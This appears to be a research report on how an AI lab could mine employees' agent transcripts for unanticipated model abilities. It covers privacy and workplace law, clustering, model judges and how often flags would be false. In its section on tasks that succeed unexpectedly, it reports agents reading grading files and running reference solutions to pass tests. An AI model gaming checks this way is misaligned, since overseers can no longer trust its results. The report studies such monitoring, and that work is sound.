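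Sampling makes things worse. If the laboratory analysed a tenth of its sessions to save money, it would expect to include only 2 of the 20 and would have about a 12% chance of including none.

Even when a group is large enough to appear, its description might be wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that misleading categories are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations. However, the laboratory doesn't always need to read them, because confirming a finding requires new tasks anyway. A tester who knows only that the model may have decoded a binary format can write some new formats and test the model on them. This takes more work than reading a transcript, and some of that work will go to false leads, but it doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy. It is probably the better choice when the tests take little effort.

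### Ways to examine a small group

When a test would be expensive, or the description is too vague to design one, someone may have to look at the sessions. One option is to let very few people read them through a separate channel. Anthropic already has something like this for catching misuse. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that a different version of Clio can link results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. This version drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. If a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers can read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

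The laboratory could copy this arrangement, but with less justification. Anthropic's safety team is looking for people who break the rules, whereas the engineers who decoded a file have done nothing wrong, which is a reason to make the channel narrower. Its readers should not manage anyone whose sessions they read, and their reports should describe the ability without naming the people.

Another option is to ask session owners first. A program flags a session and messages its owner, and no human learns who the owner is unless that person agrees to share the session. This can work even if most owners refuse, because the laboratory needs only one of the four to say yes. If each agrees independently with a probability of 30%, the chance of at least one yes is 76%. At 70%, it is over 99%. The main risk is that refusals won't be independent, since all four owners may be on the same confidential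 project and refuse for the same reason.

If employees report surprising behaviour voluntarily, nobody has to read their transcripts. People at OpenAI learned of Mayne's flowcharts this way. But the four engineers may not realise that anything unusual happened. If each had a 10% chance of reporting it, the laboratory would hear about it only 34% of the time. Asking engineers at the end of a flagged session whether the model did something surprising should raise that figure, and answering would take them a few seconds.

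It is probably best to ask employees before reading their transcripts, and to read them without permission only when the flagged ability could be dangerous, for example if a model seemed to have found a way around the company's own security. The ability to work with a binary file format doesn't meet that standard.

Human readers will also come across confidential research. A session may contain the design of an unreleased model, a password that a tool printed, or a manager's draft of a performance review. Software can replace passwords with placeholders before storage without much loss, but removing whole files would destroy the evidence. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about outside assessors, and several of their remedies would work for internal readers too. A company can limit each reader to the access their task requires, log what they open and withdraw access quickly.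 It can also delete most transcripts after a fixed period and keep only the flagged ones until testers have finished with them.

### Workplace law and employees' trust

Transcripts linked to an employee's account are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if they are entirely about work. An employer needs a legal basis for reading them, has to tell employees what it will use them for, and can't later use them for an incompatible purpose. Consent is rarely a sound legal basis, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The employer would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of its staff. Asking permission to read a session would still be a useful safeguard, because it makes the reading less intrusive.

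Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but a small group's data is hard to anonymize. Anthropic assesses its data releases against three criteria from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to single out a person, match the data to other information about that person, or infer anything specific about an individual. A description of what four people did last week could fail all three if everyone in the office knows who works on file formats.

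Some countries also give employees a collective say in monitoring. In Germany, a company with a works council, an elected body that represents the staff, needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, which would include a program that reads every agent session. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office advised employers in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers to have a clear purpose, inform workers and choose the least intrusive means of achieving it. An employer will find it hard to defend reading a transcript in secret if testing a new file format or asking the engineer would answer the same question.

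Staff may worry less about the stated purpose of collecting transcripts than about how they will be used later. In February 2026 The Information, relying on one person familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the report. When an article about the company's internal affairs appeared, the security team gave the text to the system, which could search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system then suggested which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI caught anyone this way.

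The Decoder's summary doesn't mention transcripts of work with models. But an employee who reads it could reasonably expect a searchable store of transcripts to be useful for the same job, and might move sensitive work elsewhere. People might also stop trying odd things with the model at work, and the laboratory would then miss some discoveries. Others might stage impressive sessions because they know somebody is looking for them.

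The laboratory can estimate the size of these effects by announcing the programme in one office before the others and comparing how much people in each office use the model and what they use it for. It can also reduce them by writing down who may read transcripts and for what purposes, ruling out their use in performance reviews and leak investigations, and letting staff representatives inspect the log of every transcript a reader opens.

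## Summarising, classifying and grouping transcripts

Reading 200,000 transcripts a week at five minutes each would take more than 400 full-time readers, so a laboratory has to use models for most of the reading. A model can summarise each session, assign it to a category, or estimate how hard the task was and whether the agent completed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have done some of this with their own staff's transcripts, mainly to learn what people use agents for and how much time they save. The methods suit those questions, but they tend to hide anything as rare as the 20 file-format sessions.

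### Grouping sessions without fixed categories

Clio, Anthropic's 2024 system, groups conversations without anyone choosing categories in advance. It first records a few attributes of each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary code extracts the simple facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model extracts those that require reading, such as the user's task. Another model then converts each of the language model's written answers into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. "Fix a script that loads CSV files" and "debug code for importing a spreadsheet" would get similar embeddings although they share hardly any words.

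Clio groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm called k-means. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres. There can be thousands of groups, so after a model titles them, Clio combines them into broader groups. Analysts can then start with a few dozen broad headings and open them to find narrower ones. Analysts can also colour a map of the groups by another facet, such as the refusal rate.

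Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At that rate, processing a week of the invented laboratory's sessions would cost about $100 if they were as long as chats. Agent transcripts are much longer, so the actual cost would be many times higher.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated 19,476 chats across them in several languages, so they knew where every chat belonged. Clio formed its own groups from the raw chats, and 94% ended up in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio correctly identifies the main topics of a large collection. But chats written to fit one topic are tidier than transcripts of real engineering work, and Clio could miss a group that makes up 0.01% of the data without visibly changing the score.

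Clio can find things that nobody was looking for. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was invisible in any single conversation. However, the spammers produced a lot of similar text, which Clio's k-means clustering is good at finding.

The arithmetic is much less favourable to small groups. Suppose k-means splits a group of *n* sessions into parts of *m* and *n* − *m*, whose centres are a distance *D* apart. The total squared distance falls by

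*D*² · *m*(*n* − *m*)/*n*.

If the laboratory has a group of 2,000 sessions about data files, splitting it in half reduces the total by 500*D*². Separating out the 20 file-format sessions reduces it by only 19.8*D*². To reduce the total as much as the even split does, those 20 sessions would have to be about five times as far from the rest as the two halves are from each other. The laboratory could ask for 10,000 groups, which would average 20 sessions each, but somebody would then have to read 10,000 titles, and Clio's privacy rules would still discard a group with so few people.

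The choice of facet probably matters more than the number of groups. A model asked what task the user wanted done might summarise a file-format session as "extract data from a file", which would group it with hundreds of spreadsheet conversions. The laboratory could instead ask for the hardest thing the agent worked out for itself. The model might then answer "inferred an unknown record structure from raw bytes", which would put the session in a very different group. Adding this question is easy because a model answers it, but the answer is only as reliable as the model's judgement of what was hard.

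### Sorting sessions into fixed categories

Comparing one month with another is easier with fixed categories than with k-means, which forms new groups each time it runs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a set of categories designed for AI companies. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks, but its closest match for an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's set has more than sixty specific tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The paper suggests that companies use such a list to classify their internal logs.

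OpenAI did so within three months. For its September report, it sorted the text that its researchers' coding agents generated into Epoch AI's categories. Every category of research activity grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs later grew noticeably too. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction. OpenAI also had some evidence from outside the transcripts. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knew, they had not moved to another channel staffed by people.

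A category can grow for reasons unrelated to the model. In its November report, OpenAI classified researchers' contributions by area and found that safety and alignment work had increased by 77% between January and September. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company linked the increase to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

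OpenAI has also compared its staff with outside users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers three groups that use Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work: people with personal plans, people with business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. The researchers classified requests automatically so that they didn't have to read them. They used a 4% sample of outside users to compare the groups' tasks and a 3% sample to measure growth in user numbers. Software work was the largest part of Codex use in all three groups, but OpenAI's workers used Codex more for research, engineering operations and business tasks such as recruiting and sales.

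This is useful for deciding which of the staff's tasks have no formal evaluation. If a fifth of internal work falls in a category that no test covers, the laboratory knows where to write one. It is less useful for finding a new ability within a category. Johnston and colleagues' list includes "data processing", which covers cleaning, converting and exporting structured datasets and local data files. The file-format sessions would fit there, along with every session in which someone tidied a spreadsheet. The classifier would probably not separate them, because it was instructed to label the outcome the user requested, not the tools the agent used.

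Narrower categories would help only if somebody thought of "decoding undocumented binary formats" in advance, in which case they could have written a test for it. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might advance AI in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on human workflows would miss. An "other" category would partly help. Johnston and colleagues excluded it from their comparison, as most people studying typical use would, but a laboratory looking for surprises should read it. It still wouldn't contain the file-format sessions, because they already fit another category.

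### Estimating the size of the task

A session on an ordinary topic might still stand out if the task was unusually hard. Several studies have therefore used a model judge to estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work.

The most detailed account is METR's February 2026 study of 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR wanted to know how much time AI saves, and trials in which some people have to work without it are getting expensive. GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by replacing everything the agent did between two human messages with a brief account of the actions and their outcome, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcripts to judge which requests had succeeded and estimate how long an experienced engineer with full context would have taken to produce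 the same successful output. METR instructed it to count failed work, abandoned work and overhead such as setting up the agents as zero.

To estimate how long people spent, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was working in several sessions. METR then divided the judge's estimate for a day by this figure to get a time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

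METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became, partly because people give agents work they wouldn't otherwise do. In a sample of eight pieces of finished work by one person, 3.5 were work of this kind, and they accounted for about 47% of the estimated human time. Running several agents at once also raises the factor, but the extra work may be less valuable. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others.

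A daily factor would be a poor way to spot the file-format sessions. Suppose one of the four engineers spends four hours with agents, and the judge estimates that the day's ordinary work would have taken 20 hours by hand, which gives a factor of 5. If decoding the file adds 16 hours to the estimate, the factor rises to 9, which is high but within METR's range. A busy day with two agents could produce the same factor. A 16-hour estimate for one session is much more informative, so the laboratory should keep the estimate for each session as well as the daily ratio.

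The shortened transcript would also lose the tool results. In its prompt, METR asks for a high-level account and discourages listing individual tool calls, so everything except the decoder's code might become a single line about examining a file and writing a parser. That is enough for a rough time estimate, but anyone checking how the model worked out the format would need the original transcript.

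Johnston and colleagues estimated difficulty from requests instead of finished work, and only for personal accounts. They took a 0.1% sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and had gpt-5-mini, a small model, estimate the hands-on time each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users in the sample who sent at least one request for eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work.

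This measures what people had become willing to ask for, which is indirect evidence of what they thought Codex could do. It doesn't depend on whether Codex succeeded. The share of people who send *at least one* large request also rises when people send more requests overall. If each request has a 0.5% chance of being that large, about 5% of people who send 10 requests a month will send one, compared with about 26% of people who send 60. Some of the increase could therefore come from heavier use.

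*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) compares Claude Code sessions by Anthropic's own engineers from February and August 2025, using 200,000 transcripts. The average task complexity, which a model rated from 1 to 5, rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The longest uninterrupted run of tool calls in a transcript rose from about 10 to 21 on average, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. These last two figures are counts, so they don't depend on a model's judgement, but the changes have several possible causes. The model may have improved, the product may have asked for permission less often, or the engineers may have grown more trusting.

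The Anthropic figures describe a broad change well but would be useless for finding the file-format sessions. If the invented laboratory's judge raised its rating of each of the 20 sessions from 3 to 5, the weekly average would rise by only 0.0002.

### Judging whether the model succeeded

A task's estimated difficulty is weak evidence of a model's capabilities unless the model completed the task. OpenAI's September report used an agentic classifier, meaning a model that can take several steps before giving an answer, to decide whether researchers' tasks had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention.

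The November report, OpenAI's second on the subject, focused on success without any intervention. EconoTimes gives the main results:

| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
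| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

OpenAI used an updated method to compare March and October, and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The difference between the last two rows suggests that an overall success rate is a bad guide to any particular skill. If the rate for serving code jumped from 25% to 60% after a new model arrived, that would be a good signal of a new capability, even if no formal evaluation covered that kind of work.

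This works for common tasks. OpenAI's September chart leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people. That is sensible for estimating rates, because a 50% success rate from 20 independent sessions has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. But a point for file decoding, with 20 sessions and 4 people, would fall below both minimums. If those sessions were instead part of a larger category, they would barely change its success rate. Adding 20 successes to 5,000 sessions with a 35% success rate raises the rate to 35.3%.

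The chart also leaves out uncertain outcomes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 30 of 100 tasks as successes and 30 as failures, and marks the other 40 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. File-format sessions would often be uncertain, because the engineer takes the table and leaves without saying whether it was right.

A judge that is forced to decide may get such cases wrong. METR instructed its judge, GPT-5, that a user who moves to a new topic without complaining has implicitly accepted the result, but also gave it an example to count as a failure, in which the agent failed and the user left. METR found that the judge still tended to label a session a success when the user quit without explicitly objecting. Because it processed each transcript separately, it also couldn't detect when a user had given up and started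 the same task in a new session, or when a later session had undone the work.

Treating a user's silence as success is reasonable for much everyday coding, because people usually complain when the code doesn't run. It is riskier for the file-format sessions, where a table can look right but have the wrong values in one column. Explicit thanks don't prove the output was correct either, if the engineer typed them before using the data.

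The same problem complicates a wider argument about how capable models are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside AI companies with benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the benchmarks.

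That is probably part of the explanation, but the labels could distort the comparison in either direction. Requiring no human intervention may be too strict, because people also step in when they have changed their minds or forgotten to mention something. On the other hand, a judge that counts silence as success makes agents look more reliable than they are, and one that overestimates human time makes their tasks look longer. Correcting those last two errors would widen the gap.

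### Checking a model judge

Having people label some of the same sessions is the obvious way to check the judge's labels. In METR's study, four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would take a person, and one made the same estimate for eight more using only the finished code and the related issues. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, though some were further off. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

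Taking logarithms makes sense because the tasks vary so much in length. Mistaking one hour for two then counts as much as mistaking 10 for 20. But the correlation doesn't show whether the judge's estimates are consistently too long or too short. A judge that doubled every human estimate would still score 1.0, and METR's judge did give longer estimates than the people in most of the 34 cases. The sample is also small, so even if the labels were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.68 to 0.91.

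Other checks have given lower figures:

| Who estimated the time | What the estimates were compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in METR's study | 34 estimates by METR staff | 0.83 (logarithms) |
| gpt-5-mini, in Johnston and colleagues' study | Average of the five fastest human solutions to 1,000 programming problems | 0.65 |
| gpt-5-mini, in Johnston and colleagues' study | Difficulty scores of the same problems | 0.69 |
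| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an Anthropic study | Software tasks from JIRA, a system for tracking work | 0.46 to 0.48 (logarithms) |
| People, in the same Anthropic study | The same JIRA tasks | 0.67 (logarithms) |

These figures don't show that METR's judge was the best. It could read most of what happened in a session, including the code, and its score measures agreement with people's estimates rather than with measured times. The programming problems that Johnston and colleagues used come from Codeforces, a competition website. They are clearly stated and have real solution times, but engineers' requests are rarely so self-contained. gpt-5-mini generally predicted longer times than the fastest people needed, which is unsurprising because those people are competitive programmers.

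Telemetry, the data that other systems record automatically, provides a check that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of a transcript. For one staff member, METR compared the judge's daily estimates with the number of lines of code the person had added or deleted. The line counts explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates, and including the number of issues as well explained almost no more. This is moderately reassuring because it shows that the judge could tell a busy day from a quiet one, but it doesn't show that the judge could tell how hard a problem was.

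METR also asked several people at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them. They all gave a lower factor than the one METR had calculated from the transcripts. Such estimates are not very reliable either, but together with the 34 labels they support METR's view that the judge overestimates human time. Because agents can start other agents and write to them, METR checked whether messages that seemed to come from humans really did. It found no obvious mistakes in 100 random messages from its most advanced user, which makes an error rate above about 3% unlikely for that person.

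Errors in judging success can be corrected if the laboratory knows how common they are. Let π be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. The reported rate is

*r* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π), so π = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If *s* is 90% and *f* is 30%, a reported rate of 54% means the true rate is 40%. Suppose people become less talkative as they run more agents, and the judge mistakes their silence for approval more often, so that *f* increases to 50%. The reported rate rises to 66% although the model has not improved. The laboratory therefore has to label a new sample every few months, particularly after it changes the model, the judge or the interface.

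Formal evaluations can supply some of the labels with little effort. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluations themselves need log analysis, because a score doesn't show whether an agent solved the task properly, took a shortcut or ran into a broken test. The laboratory can also use evaluation logs to check a judge. It can hide the test result, have the judge assess whether the agent succeeded, and compare the two. People then need to read only the disagreements, some of which will be due to faults in the test. Evaluation logs can't show how the judge handles sessions where the engineer stops replying, however, because they have no engineer. To check that, the laboratory needs real sessions with known outcomes, such as those that produced decoders that later worked or failed on other files.

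Estimates of time savings need a different kind of check, because transcripts contain no comparison group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that had one. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it can't confirm a saving of 1.5 to 13 times over working without AI. But a laboratory could run its judge on the transcripts from such a trial and check whether the judge's estimate roughly matches the measured difference.

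None of this shows how well a judge describes a rare session. A random sample of 400 transcripts could estimate an ordinary error rate to within about five percentage points, but it would almost certainly include none of the 20 file-format sessions. The laboratory could instead produce 50 sessions in which a model decodes newly invented formats, add them to a week's batch, and check how the system describes them. If most of the summaries mention only converting a file, the laboratory should rewrite the questions before it pays for the system to read another week of transcripts.

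## Flagging sessions that exceed expectations

A program can't flag surprising sessions until somebody defines what to expect, and people who monitor agents mostly expect them to succeed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, defines anomaly detection as identifying departures from normal or expected behaviour, but the anomalies it lists are failures and safety risks. The detector in *TrajAD* (2026), for example, looks for faulty steps so that the agent can be stopped before the next one. A laboratory looking for new capabilities has to define failure as the expected result on some tasks, so that the program flags a success.

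### Setting an expectation

The simplest expectation comes from earlier models' results on similar tasks. If last year's model decoded an undocumented file in 1 of 25 attempts, it would be surprising if the new model succeeded in 20 of 25. But an ability that nobody anticipated often has no earlier results to compare with.

Benchmark scores can partly fill the gap. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, places models and tasks on a single scale. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

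*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A model's predicted chance of success is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 5% when the difficulty is three units higher than its ability. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits this formula to results from 250 security tasks, each of which every agent attempted four times. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of agents and 42% for the bottom tier. On 66 of the tasks, even the strongest agent's predicted chance is below 50%.

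To use the formula on staff's work, the laboratory needs to estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has attempted. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts difficulty for coding benchmarks, and its predictions improve when they draw on the code repository and the reference solution as well as the problem statement, but an engineer's request has no reference solution. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when it didn't. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the best method tested put two tasks in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff's requests are at least as unfamiliar, so such predictions are too rough to flag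 a single session, though they could help to rank thousands.

Staff can also forecast what a new model will be able to do, but they may assume that it finds the same things easy as people do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) surveyed people about how one answer changed their view of what a model could do. One respondent explained, "This question is just math, it should know". Specialists would probably forecast better, and they can do so even for tasks nobody listed in advance. The laboratory could show a specialist the engineer's request and the binary file, hide the result, and ask how likely the model was to succeed.

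### Success on a task that looked too hard

To find sessions that exceed expectations, a judge estimates a task's chance of success from the request alone, so that the result can't influence the estimate. Whether the session succeeded is judged separately, and a program flags successes that had a low estimated chance.

One unlikely success means little in a large log. If staff make 10,000 attempts at tasks with a 5% chance of success, about 500 should succeed. Repeated successes on one kind of task are much more informative, since 25 attempts with the same chance should produce only one or two successes.

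The typical false alarm is a task that was easy for a reason the judge couldn't see, often because the model had already seen the answer. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such cases by subtracting predicted difficulty from observed difficulty. Their example is from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where OpenAI had found evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. Agents solved one such task 72% of the time, and it was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. A task whose answer had been seen should be easier than predicted, but this gap is small. With predictions this imprecise, roughly a quarter of all tasks would look at least that much easier than expected.

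An agent can also find the answer during the session. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, had agents attempt 77 tasks three times with each of three models. All three runs passed the tests in 88 combinations of task and model. The researchers found that in 6 of these the agent had read the files used for grading, and in 2 it had run the reference solution instead of working out its own. All of these cases involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 15 of the 88, the agent had succeeded without some or all of the guidance that developers supplied for the task. That could mean the agent took a shortcut, or that the model no longer needs the guidance.

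### A transcript far from every known group

This flag uses the same embeddings as grouping. The laboratory takes last month's groups, measures how far each new session is from the nearest centre, and flags the most distant sessions. It should use last month's groups because the 20 file-format sessions might form their own group this week, and each would then be close to a centre.

False alarms mostly come from sessions on uncommon topics. A session in which an engineer plans a wedding with the company's agent will be far from every group, as will a transcript full of corrupted text. Distance also doesn't measure success, so this flag needs a second check that the model achieved something.

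Comparing repeated runs of one task avoids the problem, because the topic stays the same. Bühler and colleagues' system, AgentSpy, records the commands an agent runs, the files it reads or writes, and the hosts it contacts. For each of these three types of resource, the system calculates what proportion of a run's activity went to each resource. The similarity of runs *a* and *b* is then

Σ min(*p*ₐ, *p*_b) / Σ max(*p*ₐ, *p*_b),

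where *p*ₐ and *p*_b are a resource's proportions in the two runs and the sums cover every resource of that type. If one run contacts two websites 10 times and 2 times, and another contacts them 20 times and 4 times, the similarity is 1. Runs with nothing in common score 0. AgentSpy averages the result over the three types.

In one example, an agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. All three runs passed all nine tests. The commands used in the first two runs had a similarity of 0.67, but those in the third had a similarity of only 0.36 to each of the others. In the third run, the agent tried Bing, DuckDuckGo and a search script that came with the task. The unusual commands were no improvement in method, since none of these searches helped and the agent fell back on the references' suspicious identifiers and the lack of a match in Crossref, a database of publications.

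In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included another task. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for runs of the same task and 0.30 for the mixed sets. This test is fairly easy because the researchers chose the other task to be as different as possible. Spotting a new way of doing the same task is harder.

The laboratory could use this method on recurring jobs, such as a nightly data check, but engineers rarely give an agent the same one-off task three times. The laboratory would also have to record activity outside the transcript. In the bibliography example, a single step in the transcript was a short program that connected to Crossref 35 times.

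### A task that starts succeeding after a model change

The laboratory counts attempts and successes for each type of task before and after a new model arrives. Drug-safety monitors make a similar comparison with disproportionality ratios, which show whether an event is recorded more often with one product than with others. If successes at file decoding rose from 1 in 25 attempts to 20 in 25, the odds against so large a rise by chance would be about 50 million to one. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but attempts by four people working on similar files are not.

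The laboratory also has to allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it tracks 2,000 types of task and flags any rise that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it can expect about 100 false flags even if nothing has changed. A threshold of one in a thousand would reduce that to two.

More often, the false alarm is a real change caused by something other than the model. *Signals* (2026) describes how Factory, which makes the coding agent Droid, tracks users' reactions after each release. After Factory changed how Droid handles ambiguous requests, users' repeated rephrasing fell by 30% within 48 hours. If a laboratory introduced a new model and a new file-reading tool on the same day, it couldn't tell which had helped. Giving the model to half the staff first would make it much easier to tell.

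People stop asking for things that don't work, so the old model's log may contain no attempts at file decoding, and therefore no success rate to compare with. A first success by the new model then shows that somebody asked, but the old model might have been able to do it too.

### Signs of surprise from the user

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used people's reactions to find failures that it hadn't thought to test for. Reasoning models, which weren't told which failures to expect, reviewed past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this use of their data. The models looked for conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. They then grouped the problems to find common themes.

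Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one such conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to remove a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user was surprised and annoyed to find all the data gone. A judge would have struggled to spot the mistake without the user's reply.

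The method can also find a problem for the wrong reason. One user wanted help rewriting messages that asked another person for a gift card. The judge treated the distress in those messages as a sign that the user might be upset, which led it to a possible scam. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

OpenAI tested the judges in two ways. In the first test, the judges used only conversations to identify known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements. This showed that the judges can detect real differences, but it didn't measure how many unknown ones they miss. In the second test, judges rated the severity of problems from 0 to 7 on a test set that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 matched the experts better than o3 did, and o3 better than o1. The ranking was the same for F1, which combines precision and recall, and the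 gains came from better recall. Using a stronger model helped more than giving a judge more time to think.

The test set contained a larger share of problem cases than ordinary traffic does, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. Suppose a flagging method catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of other sessions. Over 99% of its flags will be correct if half the test set is real cases, but fewer than 2% will be correct in traffic where one session in 10,000 is a real case.

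### Searching for delight instead

OpenAI was looking for failures, but a laboratory could use nearly the same procedure to look for users' delight or surprise, and ask its judges what the model had done to cause it. No published study appears to have tested whether this finds unexpected capabilities. Studies of users' reactions suggest that it would be harder than finding failures.

The closest evidence is *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which analysed about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. About 7% of the developers' messages were negative and 1% were positive. Only 0.03%, or about 11 messages in nine weeks, were extremely positive. A third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so they couldn't include a reaction to the answer. Developers often have to reply to a bad answer to get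 a better one, but after a good answer they can go back to work, as the four engineers did.

Positive reactions were also harder to label. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the negative labels but only 69% of the positive ones. The model often mistook pasted error messages for annoyance, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

Factory's judges look for signs of delight, which include compliments, quick approvals, first-attempt successes on complex tasks and remarks about time saved. In a small random sample of sessions, 83% contained at least one such sign. That is far more than Google's 1% of messages would suggest, probably because Factory counts much more than what users say. At that rate, the invented laboratory would flag 166,000 sessions a week. The most common theme was efficiency, with remarks such as "would have taken me hours", which are as likely to describe a familiar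 ability as a new one. Sessions in which Droid recovered from an error also scored higher on delight than sessions with no errors.

Narrower signs might work better, such as a user saying "I didn't know it could do that" or an engineer immediately trying a second file. But even a doubling like OpenAI's would help little on its own. If file decoding appeared in 1 in 10,000 sessions overall and was twice as common in surprised users' sessions, it would still appear in only 1 in 5,000 of those.

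Two other studies support using users' reactions only as one clue among several. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) combined simple signs of satisfaction, frustration and failure to choose transcripts for review. Reviewers found 82% of the chosen transcripts useful for improving the agent, compared with 54% of random ones. Among successful runs, the figures were 67% and 41%. However, the users were simulated, and the study didn't test satisfaction separately. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) trained models on the feedback implicit in real users' replies, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

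To test the idea, the laboratory could ask engineers after every session for a month whether anything surprised them, then check how many of the surprising sessions a judge finds from the transcript alone.

### How many flags would be false

Even a good flag produces mostly false alarms when real cases are this rare. Suppose it has 80% recall and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary sessions. It would catch 16 of the 20 file-format sessions, along with about 1,000 ordinary ones. A second judge that keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms would leave about 14 real cases and 20 false alarms.

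| Stage | Real cases | Other sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20 | 199,980 | 0.01% |
| After the first flag | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| After a second judge with independent errors | 14 | 20 | 42% |
| After a second judge that shares many of the first one's errors | 14 | 154 | 9% |

The 42% figure depends on the two judges making their errors independently. If the 2% figure comes from a test on ordinary sessions, it may not hold for sessions that another model has already misjudged. For example, both judges could easily accept a table of plausible but wrong values.

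*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges share errors when choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The last row of the table applies that multiple to the second judge's 2%. The true figure for flagging sessions could be higher or lower.

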